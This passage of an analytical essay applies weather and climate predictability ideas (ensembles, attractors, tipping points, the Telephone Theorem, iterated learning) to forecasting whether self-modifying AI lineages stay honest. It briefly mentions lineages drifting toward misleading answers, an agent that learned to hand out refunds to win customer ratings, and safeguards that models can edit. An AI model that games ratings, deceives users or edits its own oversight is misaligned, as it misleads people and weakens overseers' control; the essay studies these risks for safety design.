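Testing with a second model does not cleanly separate the two causes. The correction to GraphCast's weights, used without its matching starting state, improved forecasts by 7% on the first day but worsened them by 9% on the fifth, so it was hardly a general improvement to the model. The test can also miss errors that both models share and errors in the weather record they both learned from. When Vonich and Hakim allowed a separate correction to the weights for each day, the loss fell by 87%, but they suspect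 that some of this came from fitting to the particular ten days. They now also doubt their earlier suggestion that month-long fits are evidence of a longer limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted.

Developers investigating a lineage that became dishonest would face the same ambiguity. They might find that a small change to either the first model or the training procedure would have kept the lineage honest, but neither change would show what went wrong. It would be better to test each change on lineages that were not used to find it, preferably with a different base model.

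### An ensemble of lineages

The three kinds of weather and climate ensemble have fairly direct counterparts for self-modifying AI.

| Type of ensemble | What developers would vary | What the spread would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-condition | Random seeds and small changes to the first model | How far chance alone can move a lineage |
| Perturbed-parameter | Learning rate, mix of data, share of AI-written examples, pass mark for new models | Which settings the property depends on |
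| Multi-model | Base model, method of self-modification, the team that builds it | How much depends on one design |

A modest version could combine three base models, four sets of settings and five seeds, for 60 lineages. This grid would show where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the lineages are grouped by base model and settings, so that those within a group differ only in their seeds. Each lineage's final share of misleading answers is typically half a percentage point from its group's average, while the group averages are typically three points from the overall average. Running more seeds would then waste money, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about which group the real system will resemble.

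Every lineage should take the same honesty test after each round, and none should be able to read or change it. Lu and colleagues found that models with almost equal refusal rates can respond very differently to further training, so a score alone is not enough. The developers could also copy each model every few rounds, give the copies a fixed amount of extra training and test them again. They should save every version and record every change to the procedure so that they can return to the point where two lineages diverged.

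Researchers can use the same ensemble to measure *a*, the fraction of a deviation that each model passes on to its successor. They would start pairs of lineages with shares of misleading answers two percentage points apart and measure the gap one round later. If each model's share also changes at random by about 0.1 percentage points, they would need roughly 200 pairs to tell an *a* of 1 from an *a* of 1.01. Over a hundred rounds they would need far fewer, because an *a* of 1.01 would widen the gap to about 2.7 times its original size (1.01 to the hundredth power) instead of leaving it about the same.

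The computation required is the number of lineages times the number of rounds times the computation per round. If a round is an edit to an agent's code that takes an hour, 20 lineages of 100 rounds take 2,000 hours of running time, or about four days if all 20 run at once. If a round means training a leading model from scratch, even 20 lineages of ten rounds would need 200 training runs, which no company could justify. Researchers would have to use small models, as PolyPythias did for its repeated training runs. They would then use the small lineages to forecast the large one, and any difference in behavior between them would be model error.

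### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that n independent lineages all stay honest to the end. If each had a probability p of failing at some point, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 20 lineages with no failures, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%. A single failure among the 20 would raise the bound to about 22%. Excluding failure rates above 1% takes about 300 lineages with no failures, and excluding rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

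These bounds apply only to the number of rounds the lineages ran. If one also assumes that each round carries the same, independent risk, 20 clean lineages of 100 rounds amount to 2,000 clean rounds, which bounds the risk at about 0.15% per round. Over a thousand rounds, that bound still allows a survival chance as low as 22%.

Researchers can do better if warning signs appear before failures. Suppose that one lineage in 20 reaches a misleading share of 10%, and that one in 20 of those goes on to fail completely. Direct testing would find about one failure in 400 lineages. Researchers could instead make many copies of each lineage that reaches 10%, continue them with new seeds and multiply the two probabilities, which takes less computation. This method would miss a sudden loss such as the collapse of the simulated customer-service agent.

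All these figures depend on the lineages failing independently, and they may well share blind spots. If the 20 lineages come from four base models, and all lineages from one base model succeed or fail together, they count as four and the bound rises to 53%. More seeds would not lower this bound, and more base models would do so only if their developers used substantially different training text or methods. Errors in the honesty test also affect the results for every lineage. If the test detects only half of the lineages that fail, the true failure rate could be as high as about 28% despite 20 clean results. As with Pangu-Weather, a second test written by other people would help, but it would not catch errors common to both tests.

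The other obstacle is that a forecast of the thousandth model, made before the first round, has only one outcome, which comes too late to affect the decision to begin. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can score a ten-day forecast ten days later, and they get hundreds of new results a year. Checking short-range forecasts instead is not enough, as the fish forecaster showed: its probabilities looked reasonable at four steps but were badly wrong at eight.

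Climate scientists cannot wait until the end of the century to check their forecasts either, so they rely partly on their understanding of the physical processes. AI researchers have much less understanding of the processes they are forecasting. They can, however, run lineages of small models for many more rounds than the main one, publish forecasts for them at one, ten and a hundred rounds, and measure how quickly calibration gets worse. This would test their methods of long-range forecasting, but it would test their forecast for the main lineage only to the extent that large models change from round to round as small ones do.

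## Long-run statistics that can be predicted when the path cannot

Climate scientists project average temperatures for the 2060s with models much like the weather models that cannot forecast a given day next month. If AI lineages resemble the climate in this respect, designers might be able to predict how often the thousandth model misleads people even if they cannot predict any of its answers.

In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), Lorenz defined weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at one instant, and climate as the statistics of its states over a long but finite time. He distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. Predictions of the first kind start from the present state and follow events in order, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. Predictions of the second kind concern how the statistics depend on outside conditions, such as the amount of carbon dioxide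 in the air. These predictions hardly depend on today's weather, but Lorenz pointed out that they are conditional, since an answer about doubled carbon dioxide becomes a forecast for the next century only if someone also predicts the doubling.

A simple energy budget shows why the second kind can work. Averaged over many years, the Earth radiates about as much heat as it absorbs from the Sun:

σT⁴ = (1 − A)S/4

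Here T is the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, σ is a physical constant, A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (about 0.3) and S is the strength of the sunlight (about 1,361 watts per square metre). These values give a T of about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C, without any wind measurements. Greenhouse gases make it harder for heat to escape, which keeps the surface about 33 degrees warmer than that. If the Sun became 1% brighter, T would rise by about 0.6 degrees, before any knock-on effects.

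### The long-run distribution

The chaotic map x → 4x(1 − x) also has predictable statistics. A typical trajectory spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. The angle θ that doubles at each step explains this. Over a long run θ spreads evenly between 0 and 1, and x is below 0.25 whenever θ is below 1/6 or above 5/6, which together make up a third of the range. The full density is

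p(x) = 1 / (π√(x(1 − x)))

The map's long-run distribution gives the share of time that a typical trajectory spends in each part of its attractor. The starting points 0.300 and 0.301 lead to unrelated trajectories with the same distribution. Each trajectory's average over a thousand steps will typically be within about 0.011 of 0.5. Some starting points are exceptions, such as 0.75, which the map leaves at 0.75 forever, but a starting point picked at random has zero probability of being one.

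Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, recommends using equations for probability densities to describe both weather and climate prediction. An ensemble forecast begins as a narrow density around today's estimated state and spreads out until it matches the long-run distribution, after which knowing the starting state no longer improves the forecast.

Outside conditions determine that distribution. If the 4 in the map becomes 2.5, every starting value between 0 and 1 leads to 0.6, and the long-run average rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

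In the earlier example, each model passes on half of its share of misleading answers, and every round adds one percentage point. A lineage that starts at 15% and one that starts at zero are only about 0.015 points apart after ten rounds, and both converge to 2%. Their designers can predict the thousandth model's share very well, but the first model's honesty has almost no effect on it, because the filter and the supply of new errors determine the result. If there is a single attractor, extra work on the first model's honesty helps for the first few rounds but makes almost no difference after that, unless it also improves the process.

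### Horizons that depend on the quantity

Forecasters can predict many quantities between tomorrow's weather and the long-run climate, but only for a limited time. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) measured how long a range of these quantities stay predictable. They compared 107 of ECMWF's ensemble forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each with 51 members and 32 days long, with a reference ensemble of 100 weather sequences from the same season in earlier years. The forecast skill horizon is the time at which the forecast stops being significantly better than this record of past weather.

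They scored both ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (P(x) − H(x))² dx

P(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most x, and H(x) is 0 below the observed value and 1 at or above it. A perfect forecast scores zero. A forecast that is certain of a temperature three degrees off scores 3. A forecast that gives even odds to the right temperature and a temperature three degrees too high scores 0.75.

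The table, from *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015), gives the horizon in days for temperature about 1.5 kilometres above sea level, including details as small as about 170 kilometres.

| Region | 40-minute average | 2-day average | 8-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern hemisphere | 23 | 25 | more than 28 |
| Southern hemisphere | 16.5 | 18 | 25 |
| Tropics | 22 | 26 | more than 28 |

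In the table, "more than" means that the forecasts still had an advantage when they ended. Averaging over space also helped, though generally less. When Buizza and colleagues removed all details smaller than about 3,000 kilometres, the horizon for the 40-minute averages rose to 23 days in the southern hemisphere and more than 32 days in the northern. Forecasts of monthly average sea-surface temperature in the tropical Pacific, where El Niño develops, can be skilful up to a year ahead.

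These horizons are longer than the two weeks or so that Zhang and colleagues found, partly because the standard is lower. A forecast only has to be detectably better than one based on past records, and Buizza and colleagues acknowledge that few people can use such a small advantage. Ensembles also extend the horizon. For air pressure patterns in the northern hemisphere, it was 17 days for a single forecast and 22 days for the ensemble.

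Lorenz argued that a series that never repeats itself remains unpredictable at infinite range even after it is averaged. But the limit on prediction can keep moving further out as the averages get longer. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead and ten-year averages twenty years ahead. The limit for such averages depends on how slowly large errors reach their maximum, and the growth rate of small errors may be a poor guide to that.

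Language models show a similar difference between coarse and fine quantities. Average accuracy was consistent across the PolyPythias training runs, but agreement between runs on individual questions was only moderate. Nobody has measured how either changes over many rounds of self-modification, so the comparison supports forecasting averages but doesn't show how far ahead those forecasts would hold.

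### When the statistics mislead

So far we have assumed that a system has one attractor. Lorenz called a system transitive if it has a single set of long-run statistics and intransitive if it has two or more, in which case its starting state can determine which set it settles into. Laboratory experiments with rotating pans of fluid produce both types. Earth's energy budget can become intransitive too, because a colder Earth has more ice and reflects more sunlight, so the same Sun may sustain either a warm planet or a frozen one. Lorenz noted that some of the simplest climate models have both of these steady states, and that nobody knew whether the real climate was intransitive.

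When a system has several attractors, the statistics of one lineage may be useless for predicting another's, but the designers' choice of starting state can have a permanent effect. That choice doesn't need to be precise, as long as the start is well inside the right basin and the basins are not riddled like those Ly and Gong described.

A third type of system looks intransitive for a long time and then switches. Lorenz called it almost intransitive, and mentioned a conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them are an example. Suppose a lineage starts in an honest regime and has a 1 in 500 chance each round of switching to a dishonest one. It has an 82% chance of staying honest for its first hundred rounds, and all its statistics over that time would look settled. The simulated customer-service agent that behaved stably for fifty rounds and had collapsed by the sixtieth may have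 been in a system of this type.

Slow variables cause a related problem. The ocean changes more slowly than the air, and ice sheets more slowly still. Hasselmann (1976), in *Stochastic climate models*, observes that climate records vary more at lower frequencies, from about one cycle a month down to one in a million years. As a record gets longer, it therefore includes new variation, and its average settles much more slowly than an average of independent observations would.

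Slow variables also make some predictions easier. Lorenz remarked that a forecast that the next ice age will not begin within a hundred years would almost certainly be correct. But he concluded that, in general, the more predictable a climate's path is, the harder its long-run statistics are to predict. If next year resembles this year, then this year is a poor sample of the long run, and estimating the long-run statistics takes a simulation that extends beyond the period over which the path can be forecast.

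The same trade-off applies to a lineage in which each model passes on a fraction *a* of its deviation from the average. For estimating that average, N successive rounds are worth about

N(1 − a)/(1 + a)

independent observations. If *a* is 0.5, a thousand rounds are worth 333 observations, but the effect of the starting state disappears within about ten rounds. If *a* is 0.99, half of an initial advantage in honesty survives for 69 rounds, but a thousand rounds are worth only five observations. Designers whose initial choices last will therefore find it hard to learn the long-run statistics from experience.

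Outside conditions can also change past a tipping point, a value beyond which an attractor disappears and a small further change moves the system somewhere else. Suppose each round adds u percentage points of new misleading answers, and again that the filter works only while their share is below 20%. The share settles at 2u, which is 2% if u is 1, 10% if u is 5 and 19.8% if u is 9.9. Once u passes 10, the share rises above 20%, the filter fails and the share keeps climbing. Reducing u to 5 afterwards does not bring the lineage back, because it has left the basin in which the filter works.

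A slow change in u can hide this. If u starts at 1 and grows by 0.01 per round, the share rises almost linearly, by about 0.02 percentage points per round. The filter stops working shortly after round 900, but the first 500 rounds contain no sign of this, and extending their trend would give a predicted share of 22% for the thousandth model. Designers could learn of the threshold only by understanding the filter or by testing it on worse data than it normally gets.

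An average can also stay almost the same while rare events become much more common. Suppose the models' misleading shares follow a bell curve around 2% with a standard deviation of half a point, and any model above 3.5% can do serious harm. About one model in 740 is above that line. If the average rises by half a point, to 2.5%, about one in 44 is above it, which is about 17 times as many.

### What stays outside an AI lineage

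Predictions of the second kind are useful only if something remains outside the system. Write the process as

x(t+1) = F(x(t), c)

where c stands for the outside conditions. If c stays fixed, designers can ask what long-run distribution it produces. If the lineage also changes c, then c belongs to the state, and a prediction for one fixed value of it may never come true.

Climate science has a mild form of this problem. Leith (1978), in *Predictability of climate*, described feedback in which changes in the average behaviour of the fast part of the climate, such as the air, alter the slow part that acts as its surroundings. The Sun, however, is an outside condition that the weather does not affect. An AI lineage can affect all of its main outside conditions, at least to some degree. These are the training data, the objectives, the tests used to decide which models to keep and the market in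 which companies sell them.

*Training data.* Developers can store a collection of human-written text so that no later model can alter it, but they cannot preserve its influence as easily. If training starts with only human text and each round adds AI-written text equal to a tenth of the original collection, the human share falls to half after ten rounds and to 9% after a hundred. Fresh text from the web is an outside condition of Leith's sort, because models write part of it and people increasingly use models to help write the rest.

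Objectives and tests are the easiest parts to keep fixed. A company can store a scoring formula or a set of test questions where no model can edit it, as the researchers did in the Hyperagents experiments. But someone has to apply the standard. When a model grades another model's honesty, its interpretation of the written definition may drift even if the definition stays the same. One evaluator that had lost its fixed reference points started to pass almost everything. Checks that need no interpretation, such as whether a program returns the right number, are the most likely to stay outside the models' influence, but honesty can rarely be checked that way.

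Designers do not control what customers pay for or what competitors release. If users prefer agreeable models to truthful ones, that preference will influence every round of modification, much as the customer ratings influenced the agent that learned to hand out refunds. Widespread use of AI may also change what people prefer.

AI is beginning to influence the pace of its own development. Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI's automation of research as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company has already crossed it. Cotra relied on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates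 AI models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss looks like the best candidate for a predictable long-run statistic in AI. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece of text before seeing it, and N is the number of pieces. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next piece a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Because the loss averages over so many small predictions, one would expect it to change smoothly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in this kind of prediction is key to understanding progress in AI, and gives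 the company's record of it. On a sample of OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, usually have the form

L = E + kC^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and E, k and α are constants. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above E shrinks by the same fraction every year, so the yearly improvement gets smaller. The record shows the opposite. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out that of an internal model. The loss fell by about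 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate bring as much improvement as more than five years at the old one.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which makes it less likely that the shape is purely an artefact.

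In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation for the break without assuming that AI had begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then two years of research and a delayed increase in computing power took effect almost together. This explanation fits the timing well, and we cannot tell from the published losses how much AI assistance added.

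A scaling law is a prediction of the second kind. It gives the loss for a given amount of computing power and a given training method, so forecasting future loss also requires predicting both of those. Lorenz similarly warned that climate formulas fitted to modern measurements may not apply to an ice age, because all those measurements come from a warm period between ice ages. The smooth trend before 2026 was good evidence of what would happen under the conditions of those years, but it did not indicate that those conditions were about to change.

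Combining several developers' results can hide such changes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread, examines an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The industry's best score on this index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Progress sped up at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, but the second change is not visible in the industry's best score. The thread suggests that both changes may reflect the arrival of the same training technique.

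Even a perfect forecast of loss would not have predicted what models can do. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of a response by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

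*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The mismatch between loss and capability also goes the other way, since loss shows a break in early 2026 but two capability indices do not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

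Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits for loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Developers would then set a limit on loss instead of forecasting it, but capability could still grow in other ways. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that, at constant loss, open-weight reasoning models still gained capability 52% as fast as the best of them (range 35% to 75%). If leading private models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on loss alone could at most halve the pace of progress.

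We can infer even less about a model's values from its loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with skills such as coding. If a company trained one copy of a pretrained model to be honest and another to deceive its users, both would have the same pretraining loss.

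## Which information survives many rounds

Long-run averages are often predictable because the starting point no longer affects them. Designers who want the thousandth model to inherit something from the first instead need a feature that every round passes on. A box of gas is a useful extreme case because collisions between its molecules erase nearly every trace of how the gas started.

### What collisions leave intact

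Molecules in air can be modelled as billiard balls that lose no energy when they collide. Suppose a player aims one ball along a row of others spaced ten ball-widths apart, but is off by a tiny angle. The ball hits its neighbour slightly off centre, and the neighbour leaves with an angular error about ten times as large. After nine collisions, an error of a billionth of a degree has grown to about one degree. Molecules in air collide billions of times a second, so nobody can predict one molecule's path for long.

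Collisions move energy from ball to ball without changing the total, so someone who knows the total energy to within 1% today will still know it to within 1% next year. The number of balls and the size of the box also stay the same. Only these three quantities remain useful for predicting the gas far ahead, which is why physicists describe a gas by a few numbers such as temperature, pressure and volume.

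Strictly speaking, the rest of the information still exists. The laws of motion are reversible, so someone who knew every digit of the final positions and velocities could work out the initial ones. But the information about the start is now spread over digits far past the decimal point and over relations between many balls. For example, someone who learns only that two hidden coins match has a full bit of information about the pair but none about either coin. An observer who can measure only a limited number of digits cannot recover the information in practice.

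Conserved quantities are also exceptional in a broader sense, because the output of nearly every rule is unpredictable to anyone missing even a small part of the input. Suppose a rule is picked at random from all those that turn a million input bits into one output bit. An observer who knows all but 50 of the input bits still has 2^50 possible inputs to consider, and about half of them give a 1. The best forecast therefore differs from 50% by only about a millionth of a percentage point. A majority vote is an exception. If the million bits are random, the known ones settle the result about 96% of the time. Designers with imperfect knowledge of the first model can predict a property many rounds later only if, like the majority vote, it is usually unaffected by the details they don't know.

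### The Telephone Theorem

John Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) extends the reasoning about gases to any chain in which each state produces the next. The name comes from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The theorem uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = the sum over all x and y of p(x, y) × log₂[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

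The information that one state contains about another is zero if the two are independent. The main assumption is that the states X(0), X(1), X(2), ... form a Markov chain, meaning that each state depends on the earlier ones only through the state just before it. The information that X(1) contains about X(0) must also be finite.

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, turned Wentworth's sketch into a formal proof. Let f(t) be the probabilities that someone who sees X(t) should give to each possible first state. The theorem states that f(t) contains everything X(t) reveals about X(0), and that f(t) converges to a limit as t grows. The proof has four steps:

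1. A link in the chain can lose information about the first state but cannot add any, so I(X(0); X(t)) never rises.
2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero, so it levels off.
3. After some round, all further losses together are smaller than any amount ε one cares to name. For a Markov chain, the loss between rounds t and t+k equals what X(t) would still reveal about X(0) to someone who already knew X(t+k).
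4. Since the earlier state would add almost nothing, both states give almost the same probabilities for X(0), so f(t) and f(t+k) nearly agree.

In the long run, a chain keeps only the information that it passes on almost perfectly. The state X(t) has to include everything that could carry information. If a company keeps the first model on a disk that no round can change, the disk is part of X(t), and all the information about the first model survives even if no later model resembles it.

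A single bit shows how fast imperfect copying destroys a message. Suppose a bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1 and flips with probability 0.01 in each round. Each round multiplies its correlation with the original by 1 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.98, so after n rounds the correlation is 0.98^n.

| Rounds | Correlation with the original | Chance of matching it | Bits of information left |
|---|---|---|---|
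| 1 | 0.98 | 99% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 91% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 57% | 0.013 |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 50.002% | about 10^-9 |

Preserving information about the first model is different from preserving a property. If the bit were certain to flip every round, no information would be lost, since anyone could work out the original value by counting rounds, but the bit would have the wrong value half the time. Conversely, the lineage that settles at 2% misleading answers wherever it starts stays fairly honest but retains no information about the first model. Designers mainly care about the property, and they need information to survive only if the property depends on something that only they supplied.

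### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the limit of an endless chain and doesn't give the rate at which information is lost. A bit with a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each round loses all information about its starting value in the limit, but if a company plans a thousand rounds, the chance that the bit flips at all is only about 0.1%.

For simple chains, we can calculate the rate of decay. In a comment on *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, Wentworth notes that the conserved quantities of a Markov process correspond to eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1. This means each round multiplies the expected value of such a quantity by 1. The factor plays the same role as *a*, the fraction of a deviation that each model passes on. With a factor of 0.98, a quantity has a half-life of about 34 rounds, and with 0.999, about 693.

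Another reader there suggests looking at "conditionally conserved" quantities, which last only under certain conditions. A material keeps its colour, for example, as long as it doesn't melt or otherwise change phase. Such quantities seem a better model than energy for most properties of an AI system. Honesty might persist for hundreds of rounds while the training method stays the same, then vanish when a model switches to a different method.

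Jenner and colleagues argue that most concepts people find useful concern middle distances, which the theorem doesn't cover. For example, someone standing a few feet from a spinning gear can see how fast it turns, but noise would drown out that information long before it reached another galaxy. Their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, also corrects two common readings of the theorem. Wentworth has cited it as a reason to expect that only a short summary survives, but it sets no limit on the size of the summary and holds equally for chains that preserve everything. The theorem also doesn't require each link to copy anything exactly. Information can survive if the errors shrink fast enough from round to round, for instance because the number of independent copies keeps growing.

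Their most relevant objection for AI is that mutual information doesn't measure whether anyone can use the information. A function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse can preserve every bit of its input, even though a reader can't learn anything useful from the output. The thousandth model might contain a complete record of the first model's values in a form that has no effect on its behavior.

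A commenter on Wentworth's post called the mathematics nearly tautological, since it amounts to observing that a chain cannot keep losing information forever. That is a fair description of the proof, but the theorem still gives designers a useful test. If they expect a feature of the first model to last indefinitely, they should be able to identify what passes it on without loss.

### When each learner teaches the next

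A model that trains its successor passes on examples, and the successor has to infer from them how to behave. Researchers who study the evolution of language call this process iterated learning when it repeats over generations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds on a theorem about it that Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007. The theorem applies to Bayesian learners, which start with a prior (a probability for each possible hypothesis) and update it on the data they see. If all the learners share the same prior and each learns from the previous one's output, the chain converges to that prior, whatever the first data were.

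The reason fits on one line. Suppose that a learner holds each hypothesis h with its prior probability p(h) and produces data d with probability p(d|h). The next learner sees d and adopts hypothesis h′ with probability p(h′|d). The chance that it ends up with h′ is

the sum over h and d of p(h) p(d|h) p(h′|d) = the sum over d of p(d) p(h′|d) = p(h′)

Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, the chain will reach the prior from any starting point.

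Suppose hypothesis A has a prior of 80% and hypothesis B has 20%, and each example a learner produces fits that learner's hypothesis 90% of the time. If every learner sees one example from the previous learner, the tenth will hold A with a probability of about 80%, even if the first held B. The effect of the first learner's hypothesis halves in about one round. With five examples per learner, it takes about 17 rounds to halve, so passing on more examples slows the loss but does not prevent it.

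Experiments with people have found the same pattern. Guo and colleagues cite one in which each person in a chain learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Within four generations, the chains had settled on a rising straight line, whatever relation the first person had seen. The process can also turn a weak preference into a firm rule. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation in which small neural networks learned the meanings of quantifiers, words such as "all" and "most", over 300 generations of ten networks each. The networks learned monotone meanings slightly more easily than others. A monotone meaning either stays true when a set grows or stays true when it shrinks. Under some settings of the simulation, chains that began with random meanings consistently ended up with monotone ones.

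The theorem implies that the examples AI designers give the first model may matter less in the long run than the learning tendencies they build into every model. But it assumes that all learners have the same prior. A self-modifying model may give its successor a different architecture or base model, which changes the prior.

### Language models trained on their own text

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on two language models with seven billion weights each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers then fine-tuned the original base model on them, so only the text carried over from one generation to the next. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds.

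The main measure was compositionality, which is high when sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. In LLaMA-2 it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, which made training on its own text look like an improvement, but it fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In a second chain, which began with artificial text that followed perfectly regular rules, compositionality started at 0.52, peaked at 0.54 and fell to 0.33. The gap between the two chains shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, as expected from the theorem. The measure was still falling in the tenth generation, so it is less clear what the chains were approaching.

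Rare features disappeared first. The most common quarter of sentence constructions kept 88% of its original diversity, while the rarest quarter kept only 32%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for purely grammatical ones. The models also replaced some irregular verb forms with regular ones. By the third generation they had replaced "wrung" with "wringed", but in the tenth they still used "went" correctly 94% of the time.

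Guo and colleagues then discarded 30% of the passages in every generation. Discarding them at random made no clear difference, and compositionality again ended at 0.33. They also tried having a larger model score the passages on whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether they were consistent and whether they survived summarising. Keeping the best 70% held compositionality at 0.48, above its starting level. Irregular verb forms still became 15% less common, compared with 43% without the filter. The filter preserved the structure that made passages useful but only slowed the loss of irregular verbs, which hardly affected the scores.

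### Language models that rewrite each other's text

Other researchers leave the models unchanged and pass only a text from one to the next. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 human-written texts. The models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For each property of the text, the researchers fitted a straight line:

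final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the whole chain would bring the property to I/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. If s is 0, the starting text makes no difference after 50 steps, and if s is 0.9, 90% of any initial difference remains.

Toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, quickly converged to nearly zero. When the models only rephrased texts, positivity changed little. Looser instructions led to stronger attraction, possibly because each step then depends more on the model's tendencies and less on the text it receives. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions also seemed to pull texts more strongly toward low toxicity than their base versions did.

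Testing only one step could rank models wrongly. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral's output was less toxic than the smaller Llama 3 model's after one step, but much more toxic after nine. Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every condition, but this result needs some caution because they fitted straight lines, and a line with a slope below 1 always has an attractor, even if the attraction is very weak. Such a line also has only one attractor, although with both Llama 3 models the positivity of the texts split into two clusters.

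Repeated paraphrasing can preserve a text's meaning while its wording settles into a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times. The models soon alternated between two versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one two steps earlier. The cycle persisted when the researchers varied the instructions or switched between four models, so it did not depend on any single model. Models with stronger cycles tended to keep more of the original meaning. Each starting sentence led to its own cycle.

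Facts survive less well when each step requires more interpretation. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short documents into another language and back 100 times. When a small Llama model translated news articles, factual accuracy fell more than four times as steeply through Thai as through French. One article reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a £50,000 car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. The number survived, but the currency changed, and so did who did what to whom. Stricter instructions and less random word choice reduced the distortion but didn't stop it.

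More capable models also lose content. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), 19 models edited documents from 52 professional fields, including computer code and music notation. Leading models from earlier in 2026, such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. At a constant rate, they would corrupt about 1.4% per interaction and leave 24% intact after 100. The actual errors were sparse but severe, so edits could easily look harmless until one damaged something important.

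None of these chains is a full lineage, because people wrote the instructions and the models did not change their own training. But they suggest that a feature lasts if the task requires each step to keep it, if selection favours it, or if the models tend to produce it anyway.

### Candidates for lasting properties in AI

*Hard-coded constraints.* Take the rule that training a successor requires keys held by two people. A constraint C is an invariant if it holds for the first state x(0), and if

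C(x) implies C(F(x)) for every state x that the lineage can reach

The second condition is harder to meet because it covers every change that any future model might make. Something outside the models' control, such as separate hardware and people who refuse to give up their keys, has to preserve the constraint. A safeguard in code that the models can edit, like SICA's overseer, is much weaker. If later models change their behaviour mostly by editing their memory, control over training no longer matters much.

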